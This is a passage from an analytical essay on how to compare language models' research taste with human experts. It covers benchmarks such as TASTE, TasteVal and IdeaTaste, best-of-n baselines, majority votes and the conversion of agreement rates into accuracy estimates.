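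The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the distractor in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2%. On the remaining pairs, their choice changed with the order. Random guessing would produce these three outcomes for 25%, 25% and 50% of pairs, respectively.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared whole collections of ideas. They extracted 11,683 ideas from papers at three machine learning conferences and in *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier works behind each one. Nine models each generated a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those works. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted every idea, including its own, by motivation and by method, with seven categories for each.

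The main measure is total variation distance, the share of one collection that would have to change category to match the other. On motivation, the distance between human and model ideas ranged from 0.35 to 0.52. Almost all of this came from a single category, ideas that connect separate bodies of work, which made up 12.1% of human ideas but 47.1% to 64.2% of the models'. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'.

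*IdeaTaste* compares models' proposals with later papers in four areas of computer science, by citations and by ideas. Citation matching measures how far each proposal's references overlap with those of the most similar human paper, and vice versa. Idea matching divides each human paper into five parts, such as its problem and its proposed approach, and measures how many of them appear in at least one similar proposal. Rarer matches count for more. The researchers scored the 2026 papers against one another to get a human baseline. The models averaged about 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas.

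The human level is low. In machine learning systems, the 2026 papers scored only 13.6% for idea matching with one another, so a model at 18% of the human level would score about 2.4%. The comparison also favours the humans, because each paper could match any of more than 5,000 others in that area but only 300 proposals from a model. To check this, the researchers had two models write as many proposals as there were papers. Matching rose slightly, then levelled off far below the human level.

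### Whether departing from the human record is a fault

An author's next step is the weakest of the three standards, because it may show what was worthwhile for that author rather than what was worthwhile in general. The distractors were other researchers' real recommendations and could be better than what the author did next, so Trehan and Chopra call their measure alignment rather than accuracy. A high score also doesn't require good taste, since always choosing the option most similar to the project summary would match the authors on 80% of pairs, more than any model did.

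Participants in a small pilot also disagreed with the authors. The ten participants, six of whom had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. On one pair, all five who answered chose the distractor.

Trehan and Chopra do not compare the participants with the models because the participants saw each pair in only one order. A rough comparison is still possible, since a model whose choice changes with the order picks the authors' direction in exactly one of the two orders. If each such pair counts as half a choice for the authors' direction, the models chose that direction 55% to 76% of the time. The participants were within that range, although they answered only a selected subset of the pairs.

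Some of the models' disagreements look like differences in values that two good researchers could easily have. One team had found a more efficient way to adapt a language model and wanted to build the method into existing systems. Gemini 3 Pro chose the same next step because it would make the efficiency gains available in practice. GPT-5.2 Pro called that engineering and chose to test whether the method worked more generally.

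But not every departure from the authors' choice was a considered alternative. When the researchers asked seven of the models to predict what the authors would choose, 73% of their earlier distractor choices stayed the same, and only 7% switched to the authors' direction in both orders. Many more should have switched if the models could predict the authors' preferences and had chosen differently anyway.

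Narrowness across thousands of ideas is a more serious problem, even if each idea is good. If many researchers rely on one model that keeps proposing connections between existing methods, they may neglect other kinds of work, and the community will lose the spread that Kitcher valued. In Chen and colleagues' study, a rating model scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly above the human papers on specificity and on avoiding boilerplate, but its total variation distance on motivation was still 0.35. A reviewer who read its ideas one at a time might not notice this narrowness.

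The task may explain part of the gap between models and humans. The prompt gave models several papers and asked them to find research gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had no such prompt. The human ideas also came from thousands of research teams, and a single researcher who wrote 11,683 ideas would probably repeat certain kinds of ideas too. The comparison therefore shows that a model has a narrower range of ideas than a research community, but it doesn't show that the model's range is narrower than one person's.

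*IdeaTaste* goes furthest in treating departure from human papers as a fault, and attributes low matching to a lack of taste rather than a difference in preference. Its evidence comes from 11 reviewers who rated 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. Half of the AI proposals shared ideas with a human paper and the other half did not. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

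| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that matched a paper | 39 | 66 | 54 |
| The papers they matched | 50 | 74 | 69 |
| AI proposals with no counterpart | 38 | 61 | 47 |
| Papers with no counterpart | 49 | 76 | 72 |

The AI proposals with no counterpart did worst on feasibility and expected success, so they probably did not include many overlooked excellent ideas. But their overall rating was almost the same as that of the matching proposals. The difference in expected success was under 8 points, based on 96 reviews of each group. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of that difference would be at least 3.6 points, so the evidence is only suggestive.

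The comparison between models fits poorly with the idea that matching human ideas measures taste. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

Most of the mismatch concerned how to solve a problem rather than which problem to choose. In one paper, human researchers worked on language models made of many specialised parts, which run slowly when the computer has to keep fetching parts from memory. They retrained the component that selects the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next. This counted as a mismatch on approach, but an engineer who couldn't retrain the model might well prefer the AI's proposal.

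The reviewers' ratings also have two weaknesses as a test of taste. Reviewers guessed AI authorship for 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers, so they may have marked down a style they recognised. The human papers also had the advantage of describing projects that had mostly succeeded, because researchers seldom publish failures. Comparing AI proposals with human proposals written before anyone had run the experiments would remove that advantage.

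## Which human a single number stands for

Even when later experiments settle which of two ideas was better, experts' scores vary, so anyone reporting a single human level has to choose which number to use. The five researchers in the earlier example got 54, 58, 62, 66 and 80 out of 100 pairs of ideas right. A model that scored 70 would beat their mean of 64 and their median of 62, but not their best score of 80.

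A majority vote gives another score, which we can't calculate from the individual scores alone. If the five make their mistakes independently, the vote will be right on about 75 pairs. But the same individual scores could also produce a vote that is right on only 40 pairs, if all five were right on those 40 and exactly two were right on each of the others, or on all 100, if no more than two people were wrong on any pair. The five could also meet and agree on an answer for each pair, and their score would then depend on who persuaded whom.

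### Five questions about the same experts

| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean | How well would one researcher, picked at random, do on average? |
| Median | What score do half of researchers beat? |
| Majority vote | How well would a panel do if its members worked alone and then voted? |
| Team score | How well would a panel do if its members talked and agreed on an answer? |
| Best of *n* | How well would the best of *n* people do? |

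The right human score to compare a model with depends on whom the model would replace. If a laboratory wants a model to make everyday choices that any of its researchers might otherwise make, the mean or median score is the fair comparison. A funder considering replacing a review panel needs the panel's score. A company that gives its most important project to its best researcher should compare the model with that researcher.

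The company also has to know who its best researcher is. If a task produces a score, the company can pay three people to attempt it and keep the best result. When the task is to choose a research direction, the company has to judge researchers by their past success, some of which may have been luck.

A different drawback of team scores is that each team provides only one result. Ten researchers give ten scores if they work alone but only two if they work in teams of five. Teams may also work under different conditions from the model. In *TASTE*, the researchers could revise their ratings after a discussion, but the models could not. When a reader asked about this, Baig and colleagues confirmed it and said that varying a model's reasoning effort was a more principled way to give it extra thinking. Anthropic's figure of 77% for human researchers on *TASTE* estimates how often they agree with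 the benchmark's labels, rather than how often they are right.

### How the best score grows with the number of people

The best of several scores rises with the number of people, even if the people are no better. For two people, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose researchers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is 0 in the long run. The gap has a standard deviation of √2, and its average size is √(2/π) times that. The better of two people therefore scores, on average,

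½ × √2 × √(2/π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56

standard deviations above the mean. For larger groups, let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one person scores below *x*, and *f*(*x*) the height of the bell curve at *x*. The chance that all *n* people score below *x* is *F*(*x*)ⁿ, so the expected best score is

∫ *x* · *n* · *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ · *f*(*x*) d*x*

| Number of people | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Average percentile of the best person |
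|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50th |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67th |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75th |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83rd |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91st |

The last column holds even if scores don't follow a bell curve. If *n* people have done the task and one more person from the same group does it, the newcomer is equally likely to finish in any of the *n* + 1 places and so has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of beating the previous best. With three people, for example, a fourth will beat the best of them a quarter of the time.

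### The baseline in TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn use a best-of-*n* baseline, reporting only the best human attempt at each task. Their 24 experts made 24 attempts at eight tasks, an average of three per task. They mention a large variance in human performance but don't report individual results. They don't explain why they chose the best attempt, but they evidently wanted a strong baseline, since they also paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

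Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, needed less than half as much computing time as this baseline to reach the same score. Its compute multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval does not account for chance variation in which experts took part.

The baseline combines results from several experts, so no single person achieved it. Different experts attempted different tasks, and even the baseline for one task can combine several people. For each score, Jaffe and Sherburn take the least computing time that any expert needed to reach it. If one expert improved quickly at first and another took longer but reached a higher score, the baseline uses the first expert's times for the lower scores and the second expert's times for the scores the first never reached. This composite is at least as hard to beat as any one expert in it.

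How much the baseline exceeds a typical expert depends on how much experts vary, which the published results don't show. Suppose, for illustration, that experts' compute efficiency follows a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of one doubling, so that an expert one standard deviation above the median needs half as much computing time as the median expert. The best of three experts is typically 0.85 doublings above the median, a factor of 1.8. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 over the best of three would then have a multiplier of about 4.1 (2.3 × 1.8) over the median expert. The best of ten is typically 1.54 doublings above the median, a factor of 2.9, so the model's multiplier over the best of ten would be about 1.4 (4.1 ÷ 2.9).

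Other assumptions about the spread give quite different answers:

| Standard deviation, in doublings | Multiplier over the median expert | Over the best of three | Over the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the same model beats the best of three experts but loses to the best of ten. The guess that top researchers have 3.7 times the taste of median researchers would imply a standard deviation of about 0.63 doublings.

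The choice of statistic also changes when models reach the human level. With a standard deviation of one doubling, the median expert would score about 0.56 on the *TasteVal* scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.59, would be slightly better than the median expert but well below the published baseline. If models keep doubling their multiplier every 3.0 months, they will pass the best of three experts about two and a half months after the median expert, and the best of ten about two months after that. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 14 months, these gaps would have been about 12 and 10 months.

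### Luck, and how many attempts each side gets

The highest score usually belongs to someone who was both good and lucky. Suppose that half of the variance between experts' attempts comes from lasting skill and half from luck, such as whether the first idea worked. The best of three is still 0.85 standard deviations above the median, but only half of that lead comes from skill. In the example with a standard deviation of one doubling, the winner's next attempt would on average be only 0.42 doublings above the median. The model's multiplier would be about 3.1 over that next attempt, compared with 2.3 over the winning one.

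Wen, Si and colleagues provide a real case of this kind of selection in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited five researchers for each of five topics in natural language processing and asked them which of two ideas had performed better in published tests. There were 45 pairs of ideas, with 6 to 12 per topic, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. For one of the two human baselines, which they call a ceiling, Wen and colleagues pooled the answers of the most accurate researcher on each topic. This baseline was right on 60.0% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% for their AI system, a difference of two pairs.

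They picked the best people using the same pairs on which they then scored them, so the ceiling includes luck. If all 25 researchers had tossed coins, the best of five on a topic with nine pairs would have got about 6.2 right on average, giving a ceiling of about 69%. The real ceiling was only 60%, perhaps by chance or because researchers on the same topic often gave the same answers, which left less variation to select from. Either way, it is not evidence that the best experts could predict results. Choosing the best people on half of the pairs and scoring them on the other half would have removed the luck.

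Best-of-*n* baselines also become hard to compare when *n* varies. If *TasteVal* had two experts on one task and five on another, the second baseline would be about 0.6 standard deviations higher, even if all seven people came from the same group. If one standard deviation were a doubling, a model equally good at both tasks would have a multiplier 1.5 times as high on the first task as on the second. A reader might then conclude that the model had better taste in the first kind of research.

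The number of model attempts should also match the number of human attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and took the geometric mean, so they compared a typical model run with the best human, which favours the humans. If the model's runs varied as much as the experts' attempts do in the example, the best of three model runs would have a multiplier of about 4.1 over the best of three experts, the same as that of a typical run over the median expert.

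They also tried keeping the best of up to three model runs. They chose the run with the highest score on validation data, which the model could see, and reported its score on hidden test data. Choosing on one dataset and reporting on another leaves less luck in the result than choosing by test score would. They built the human baseline from test scores.

It is also fair to compare experts and models at equal spending instead of equal numbers of attempts. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Three expert attempts therefore cost as much as 97 model attempts, so a comparison on a fixed budget would let the model make all 97. Three experts also use three 40-hour budgets of computing time, but the multiplier counts only one because it measures how long a single machine has to run. A laboratory could get the best-of-three result without waiting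 longer if the experts worked at once on three machines, but it would pay for three times as much computing.

### When a vote is better than the voters

The mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be right more often than its members. If three people each have an independent chance *p* of judging a pair correctly, their majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

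At *p* = 0.6, this is 0.648. Larger panels gain more, but only if their members are right more often than not.

| Each person's chance of being right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 68% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 83% |

These figures are correct only if people make their mistakes independently, and experts who have read the same papers often don't. Voting, like averaging forecasts, removes individual errors but not shared ones. Suppose each expert has an 80% chance of being right on 70% of the pairs, but only a 20% chance on the other 30%, which are misleading. The average expert is right 62% of the time, a vote of five 68%, and a vote of thousands only 70%, because it gets every misleading pair wrong.

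Wen and colleagues' main human baseline is a vote of the five researchers on each topic, who never discussed the pairs. The vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The paper's abstract presents this as the accuracy of human experts, so a reader could easily mistake it for the average individual's score.

In this case, the majority's accuracy and the average individual's accuracy were probably almost the same. Individual researchers agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote helps to make the majority. The difference is more than three standard errors, which suggests that the researchers shared some opinions, but those opinions were no more accurate than chance. If individuals agreed with the majority equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, their average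 accuracy was about 49%.

These results would arise if, on each pair, about 71% of researchers in the field preferred the same idea and the popular idea lost half the time. A larger panel would then pick the popular idea more reliably but would be no more accurate. Mathematical complexity may be one cause of the shared error, since Wen and colleagues found that it often misled the experts when the more mathematical idea was worse. They also describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, so experts might do better on ordinary pairs, and voting might then help.

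### Editors, junior researchers and the size of the panel

Voting did help in a larger study of management research, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026). The study used 120 papers that management journals published after June 2025. A language model condensed each paper into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. Raters then placed each pitch in one of four tiers. The correct answer was the tier of the journal that published the paper, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

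The participants were 48 editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches, and 174 junior researchers, who rated an average of 14.5 each. For the last row of the table, Gong and colleagues repeatedly drew random panels of junior researchers as small as the editors' panels.

| Group | Ratings per pitch | Average individual | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors and board members | 3.2 | 36.2% | 41.6% |
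| Junior researchers | 21.1 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Junior researchers in panels of the editors' size | about 3 | 31.7% | 36.1% |

The first two votes are almost equal, but it took about 21 junior researchers to match about three editors, so the votes don't show that individual junior researchers judge as well as editors. At equal panel sizes, the editors were 5.5 percentage points ahead. This gap could be chance, since the standard error of the editors' vote alone is about 5 points, and Gong and colleagues treat the groups as indistinguishable. The comparison at equal size is still the fairer one, and a real difference of this size would not have shown up in the full votes.

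The majority-vote accuracy also excludes ties. The editors tied on 31 of the 120 pitches and were right on 37 of the other 89. A journal that used such a panel would still have to decide on the tied pitches. If ties count as failures, the editors' accuracy falls to 31%. If someone broke the ties as accurately as the average editor, it would be about 40%.

Gong and colleagues compare the editors' 41.6% with 59.2% for the best of four models they had trained on publication records. The model's figure covers all 120 pitches, including those on which the editors tied. It is also the highest of the four models' scores, the lowest of which was 55.0%. But neither problem explains the model's lead, because even the weakest model beat the editors' vote by more than 13 points.

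A best-of-*n* baseline would have reversed the result, because one of the 48 editors placed all eight pitches correctly (100%). Even if every editor had had the same 36.2% chance of placing each pitch correctly, the highest scorer would typically have got six right (75%). A perfect score would have occurred in only about one in 70 such studies, so this editor may have had better judgement or recognised some of the papers, but eight answers are too few to tell.

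Choosing the better answer separately for each pitch also inflates accuracy. Gong and colleagues calculate that accuracy would be 77.5% if a pitch counted as correctly rated whenever either a pair of their models or the editors' vote was right. They call this a hypothetical upper bound, since nobody could choose this way without knowing the answers. Pairing the models with someone who chose tiers at random would give about 71% by the same rule, so most of the apparent benefit of adding the editors comes from having a second guess.

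The editors' low accuracy may also partly reflect how they used the scale. Raters in both groups agreed on exact tiers barely more than chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.047 for the editors and 0.032 for the junior researchers). But when Gong and colleagues gave partial credit for choosing nearby tiers, the editors' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.307. The editors roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. Averaging each pitch's ratings and ranking the pitches would use more of that shared judgement than a vote on exact tiers does.

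The format of the task can matter a lot. Without special training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro put 38.8% of the pitches in the right tier, but it picked the better of two pitches 77.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The editors never judged pairs, so we don't know whether they would have improved as much. They also had only written descriptions of the tiers, while the trained models had learned from 4,479 labelled examples where the lines between tiers fell. The 41.6% therefore describes panels of about three editors, each working alone and without practice on the scale, on the pitches where they didn't tie.

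A report can make such a figure clearer by stating the size of the human panel that a model matches, as *TasteBench* (2026) does for the taste of food rather than research. 627 untrained panellists rated food products, and the median panellist put 65.0% of pairs in the same order as the average of the other panellists. The best model scored 66.1% on comparable pairs, slightly better than the median panellist, but a quarter of panellists scored 75% or more. On a wider set of pairs, the model scored 68.3%, about as well as a panel of two people.

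## When the score is agreement with experts

The gold labels in *TASTE* are researchers' opinions, so even a model with perfect judgement might not score 100%. To tell whether the best model's 60% is poor, we need to estimate what a model with perfect judgement would score.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

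agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If *p* is 80%, two researchers are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Solving for *p* turns an agreement rate into an estimate of accuracy:

*p* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

| Preferences in *TASTE* | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All preferences before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strong-confidence preferences after discussion | 68% | 80% |
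| The final benchmark | 77% | 87% |

Labels on the final benchmark are right with probability *p* = 0.87, so a perfect judge would score 87%. Wrong labels also lower the scores of imperfect judges. A model that picks the better proposal with probability *q* matches the label with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Fable 5, the best model, scored 60%, which implies that it was right about 64% of the time. If so, the researchers, who were right 87% of the time, lead Fable 5 by 23 percentage points, rather than the 17-point difference between the published scores.

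The estimate is much less reliable when agreement is close to 50%. The 53% agreement has a sampling error of about 5 points either way, and 58% agreement would imply 70% accuracy. The researchers' accuracy before discussion could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

### When the formula fails

The formula treats everyone as equally accurate. If the labels are right with probability *p*₁ and the researchers who check them with probability *p*₂, then

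(2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1

Agreement of 77% between researchers and labels could mean that both are right 87% of the time, or that the labels are right 95% of the time and the researchers 80%. Unequal accuracy is plausible in *TASTE* because every label comes from a researcher with strong confidence, while the researchers who check it may have any level of confidence. If the labels are right 95% of the time, a perfect judge would score 95%.

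Pairs may also differ in difficulty. Suppose researchers are always right on 54% of pairs and guess at random on the rest. Two researchers would again agree 77% of the time. But a perfect judge would match only half of the labels on the hard pairs and score 77%, the same as a typical researcher. A model could be far better than the researchers on those pairs without scoring any higher.

The least safe assumption is that researchers' errors are independent, because researchers who read the same papers may make the same mistakes. If each researcher is right on only 65% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of about 0.5, two researchers will agree on 77% of pairs. A perfect judge would score only 65%, and a model that had learned the researchers' mistakes could score higher.

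Wen, Si and colleagues' study is a real example. About 71% of its experts seem to have preferred the same idea in each pair, so two of them would agree 59% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula would estimate their accuracy at 71%, but it was actually about 49%.

There may also be no right answer, if researchers differ only in how they weigh a project's merits. Then *p* is the share of researchers who prefer the more popular proposal. A model that always picked that proposal would score 87%, but this would show that it could predict researchers' preferences, not that it could judge research.

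### How *TASTE* gets to 92 pairs

For each prompt, Baig and colleagues compared researchers' preferences with those of the other discussion pair, both before and after the discussions.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and the confidence filter alone raised it only to 59%. Together they raised it to 68%, but that figure is based on only 58 comparisons. Agreement on the other preferences fell. Discussion may therefore have helped researchers recognise which of their preferences they could defend, without improving their preferences overall.

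Baig and colleagues think discussion added something new, because averaging a confident researcher's first scores with their partner's gave only 57% agreement, compared with 68% after discussion. But the 57% comes from 44 comparisons, and the 11-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points even if every comparison was independent. One researcher also supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons behind the 68%. That person's confident preferences after discussion matched other people's only about 2 points more often than their first preferences had.

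The next filter kept pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on the five-point scale. For proposals written for the same prompt, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different prompts, where the same filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

This produced 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The researchers then limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Agreement on these pairs was 77%, but it depended on which pairs were removed to meet the limit. When the researchers removed pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

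The finished benchmark depends on a small number of proposals and people. Two scores on a five-point scale can differ by two or more only if at least one of them is a 1, a 4 or a 5. About 14 of the 50 proposals have such a score, so each of the 92 comparisons includes at least one of them. Three of the ten researchers set 79 of the 92 labels, and four set none.

### Why the human figure is 77% or 83%

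The two human figures come from different ways of checking the labels. For many pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. To get the 77%, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label, so the two scores could come from different people. They could check 85 of the 92 pairs this way, and the other seven were ties.

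Baig and colleagues calculated the 83% using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. This is the more usual way to measure agreement, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

Combining scores from different people adds noise. If a harsh researcher gives the better proposal a 2 and a lenient one gives the worse proposal a 3, the comparison comes out wrong, even if both researchers would have ranked the two proposals correctly. Baig and colleagues therefore think 77% is slightly too low. But the 50 pairs may be easier than the rest, or the difference may be chance. Applying both methods to the same 50 pairs would help separate these explanations.

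The treatment of ties slightly favours the researchers. Their 77% score excludes the seven tied pairs, while the models had to answer every pair. If the researchers had guessed at random on those seven, their score would have been about 75%.

### How the models scored

Each model read two proposals and the human raters' instructions, then estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals and over versions with and without the original prompts.

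Of the 19 models, Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 (59%) and Grok 4.5 (58%). Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Tossing a coin on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance and the other models were indistinguishable from chance. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is the newest model in the ranking and scored 51%. The ranking does not include Opus 5.5, the leader on *TasteVal*, so it can't show whether later models have narrowed the gap.

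The ranking also depends on the prompt. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own opinions instead of predictions, Opus 5 rose to 62% while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. When they added examples of the researchers' other judgements, Kimi K3 rose to 66%. They left these examples out of the main test because the models often derived crude rules from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such rules can evidently raise a model's score without improving its taste.

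Some of the models' errors arose because they often focused on how well a proposal answered the prompt, which raters were told not to do. On pairs written for the same prompt, Fable 5 scored 31% when given the prompt and 47% without it. On pairs written for different prompts, it scored 69% with the prompt and 61% without it.

Other errors may reflect different priorities. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their judgements of importance (0.56 to 0.83) and hardly at all with their judgements of novelty. The researchers' labels correlated more with the models' judgements of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) than with their judgements of importance (0.07 to 0.23). The models could therefore recognise a quality that the researchers seemed to like, but gave it little weight. They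 may also have been poor judges of importance, so this doesn't show that their priorities were as good as the researchers'.

### Whether the models did worse than researchers

Baig and colleagues conclude that models perform worse than human researchers on *TASTE*. The reader who had asked why only the humans could discuss their judgements objected to this conclusion because, before discussion, the humans had agreed no more often than chance.

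One author replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The author had left this out because only two people worked on each label, for less than an hour each. More reasoning effort, which the author preferred to a simulated discussion, raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. The reader still wanted the conclusion changed, because people would cite it in arguments about whether AI has research taste.

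The closest published figures come from Baig and colleagues, who applied the same confidence and score-gap filters to the scores given before discussion. Researchers agreed on 46% of pairs from the same prompt and 59% of pairs from different prompts, about as well as the models did on the final benchmark. The comparison isn't direct because both the preferences and the checks on them came from before discussion, and the pairs were different. The project already has the data for a fairer test, which would compare the final labels with other researchers' first scores for the same proposals.

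Another reader doubted that either side had done enough work to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly.

### What filtering does to a claim about taste

Each researcher scored about 54 proposals, so the ten researchers could have supplied roughly 14,000 pairs. Only 166, or about 1%, passed the confidence and score-gap filters. The filters select pairs in which at least one researcher found the difference obvious, but they don't check whether other researchers agree, so they don't guarantee high agreement.

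A model that fails on obvious contrasts is more concerning than one that fails on close calls. But a model that gets the obvious contrasts right might still be no help with the choices researchers find hard. *TASTE* also doesn't offer a useful human baseline for those choices, since researchers agreed with one another only about half the time before filtering.

The choice of pairs also affects the human lead. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those 40 pairs, the researchers score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. The researchers must have matched nearly 90% of the labels on the 40 pairs, so much of their lead comes from four proposals that they mostly judged the same way.

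Relying on one person's label for each pair seems to matter less. The researchers who checked the labels had a majority preference on 79 pairs, and that preference contradicted the label on 16 of them. Based on the published breakdown, Fable 5 would score about 60% against those majorities and 62% against the labels on the same pairs.

### When models score higher than people

Models can also beat people at matching human labels without being better judges. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that computers can compare their meanings. People did small samples of 16 standard tasks, such as identifying the emotion in a message. They averaged 77.6% against the existing labels, and the best model averaged 80.1%.

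The model's lead is more convincing on some tasks than on others. When people ranked documents by relevance, they scored 87.2 out of 100, and the best model scored 96.4. The model was probably doing the task well, because people's rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85. But when two people sorted scientific papers into groups, they scored 49.2, and their groupings matched no better than chance. A model that scored higher would have matched the dataset's categories more closely, but might not have sorted the papers more sensibly.

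El Assadi and colleagues suspect that some superhuman scores come from models reproducing patterns in the labels. If 80% of the labels are right, a perfect judge scores 80%, but a model that has also learned the labellers' usual mistakes can score more. The researchers therefore use human scores to find badly designed tasks, not as an upper limit. Their human scores are rough because only two people did each English task and only one did each task in another language. Agreement between people can't be measured for the non-English tasks.

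### Testing a model against each expert in turn

A score is easier to interpret if individual experts take the same test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a model represents a group of experts as well as one of its own members does. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Leave out one expert. For each item, find the share of the remaining experts who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the expert left out.
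2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the expert's, and how often the expert's is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's count, as a share of all items, is significantly higher than the expert's minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 when the humans are trusted experts.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

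Suppose four researchers judge the same 100 pairs, and the model makes the same choice as the first researcher on 60. On the other 40, most of the remaining researchers side with the first researcher 23 times and with the model 17 times. Counting the 60 matching choices as ties for both, the researcher does at least as well as the model on 83% of pairs, and the model does at least as well as the researcher on 77%. The model is 6 points behind, which is 14 points inside the 20-point allowance. That margin is about 2.2 standard errors, so the model wins this comparison. If the results for the other three researchers are similar, it passes the test.

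A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts. Setting the allowance to zero gives a stricter test of whether the model is better than them.

The results show that raw accuracy can be misleading. In one task, people sorted word associations into 16 types, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, matched the majority's answer only 39% of the time. It still passed, because two people agreed with each other only 33% of the time. In another task, experts compared chatbot conversations. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, matched the majority 68% of the time but did not win against any of the three experts.

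Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on this test always gives the majority's answer, so a perfect score is achievable. That may not be true of accuracy against one person's labels. But the test treats the majority as right, so a model would lose marks for a correct answer that most experts had missed.

The test is also unreliable when experts barely agree. If four researchers and a model all chose at random on 100 pairs, the model would usually pass with an allowance of 0.2, because it would be about as close to the group as any researcher. Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how much the experts agree, and using a smaller allowance and more items when agreement is low.

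*TASTE* doesn't fit this procedure well, because different groups of researchers scored different prompts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) offer a version for such data in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human judgements for each item, replace one with the model's, and measure how agreement changes. By default, the model passes if they can be confident that disagreement grows by less than 10%.

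Omar and colleagues checked the method on photographs with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Below that level, such models began to pass, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. For choices between two proposals, 53% agreement is about 0.06 on this scale and 77% is about 0.54. The test would therefore mean little on the unfiltered *TASTE* preferences, but it could work on the filtered pairs if at least three researchers judged each one.

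A model that shares the views of a minority of experts will usually fail, even if those views are reasonable. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the model against each group of experts separately if the data include each expert's group.

### Scoring a model against the split

Another option is to score the model on how well it predicts how experts split. If three out of four researchers prefer Proposal A, the target is 75%. The models in *TASTE* already state probabilities, but Baig and colleagues convert them into a choice between the two proposals.

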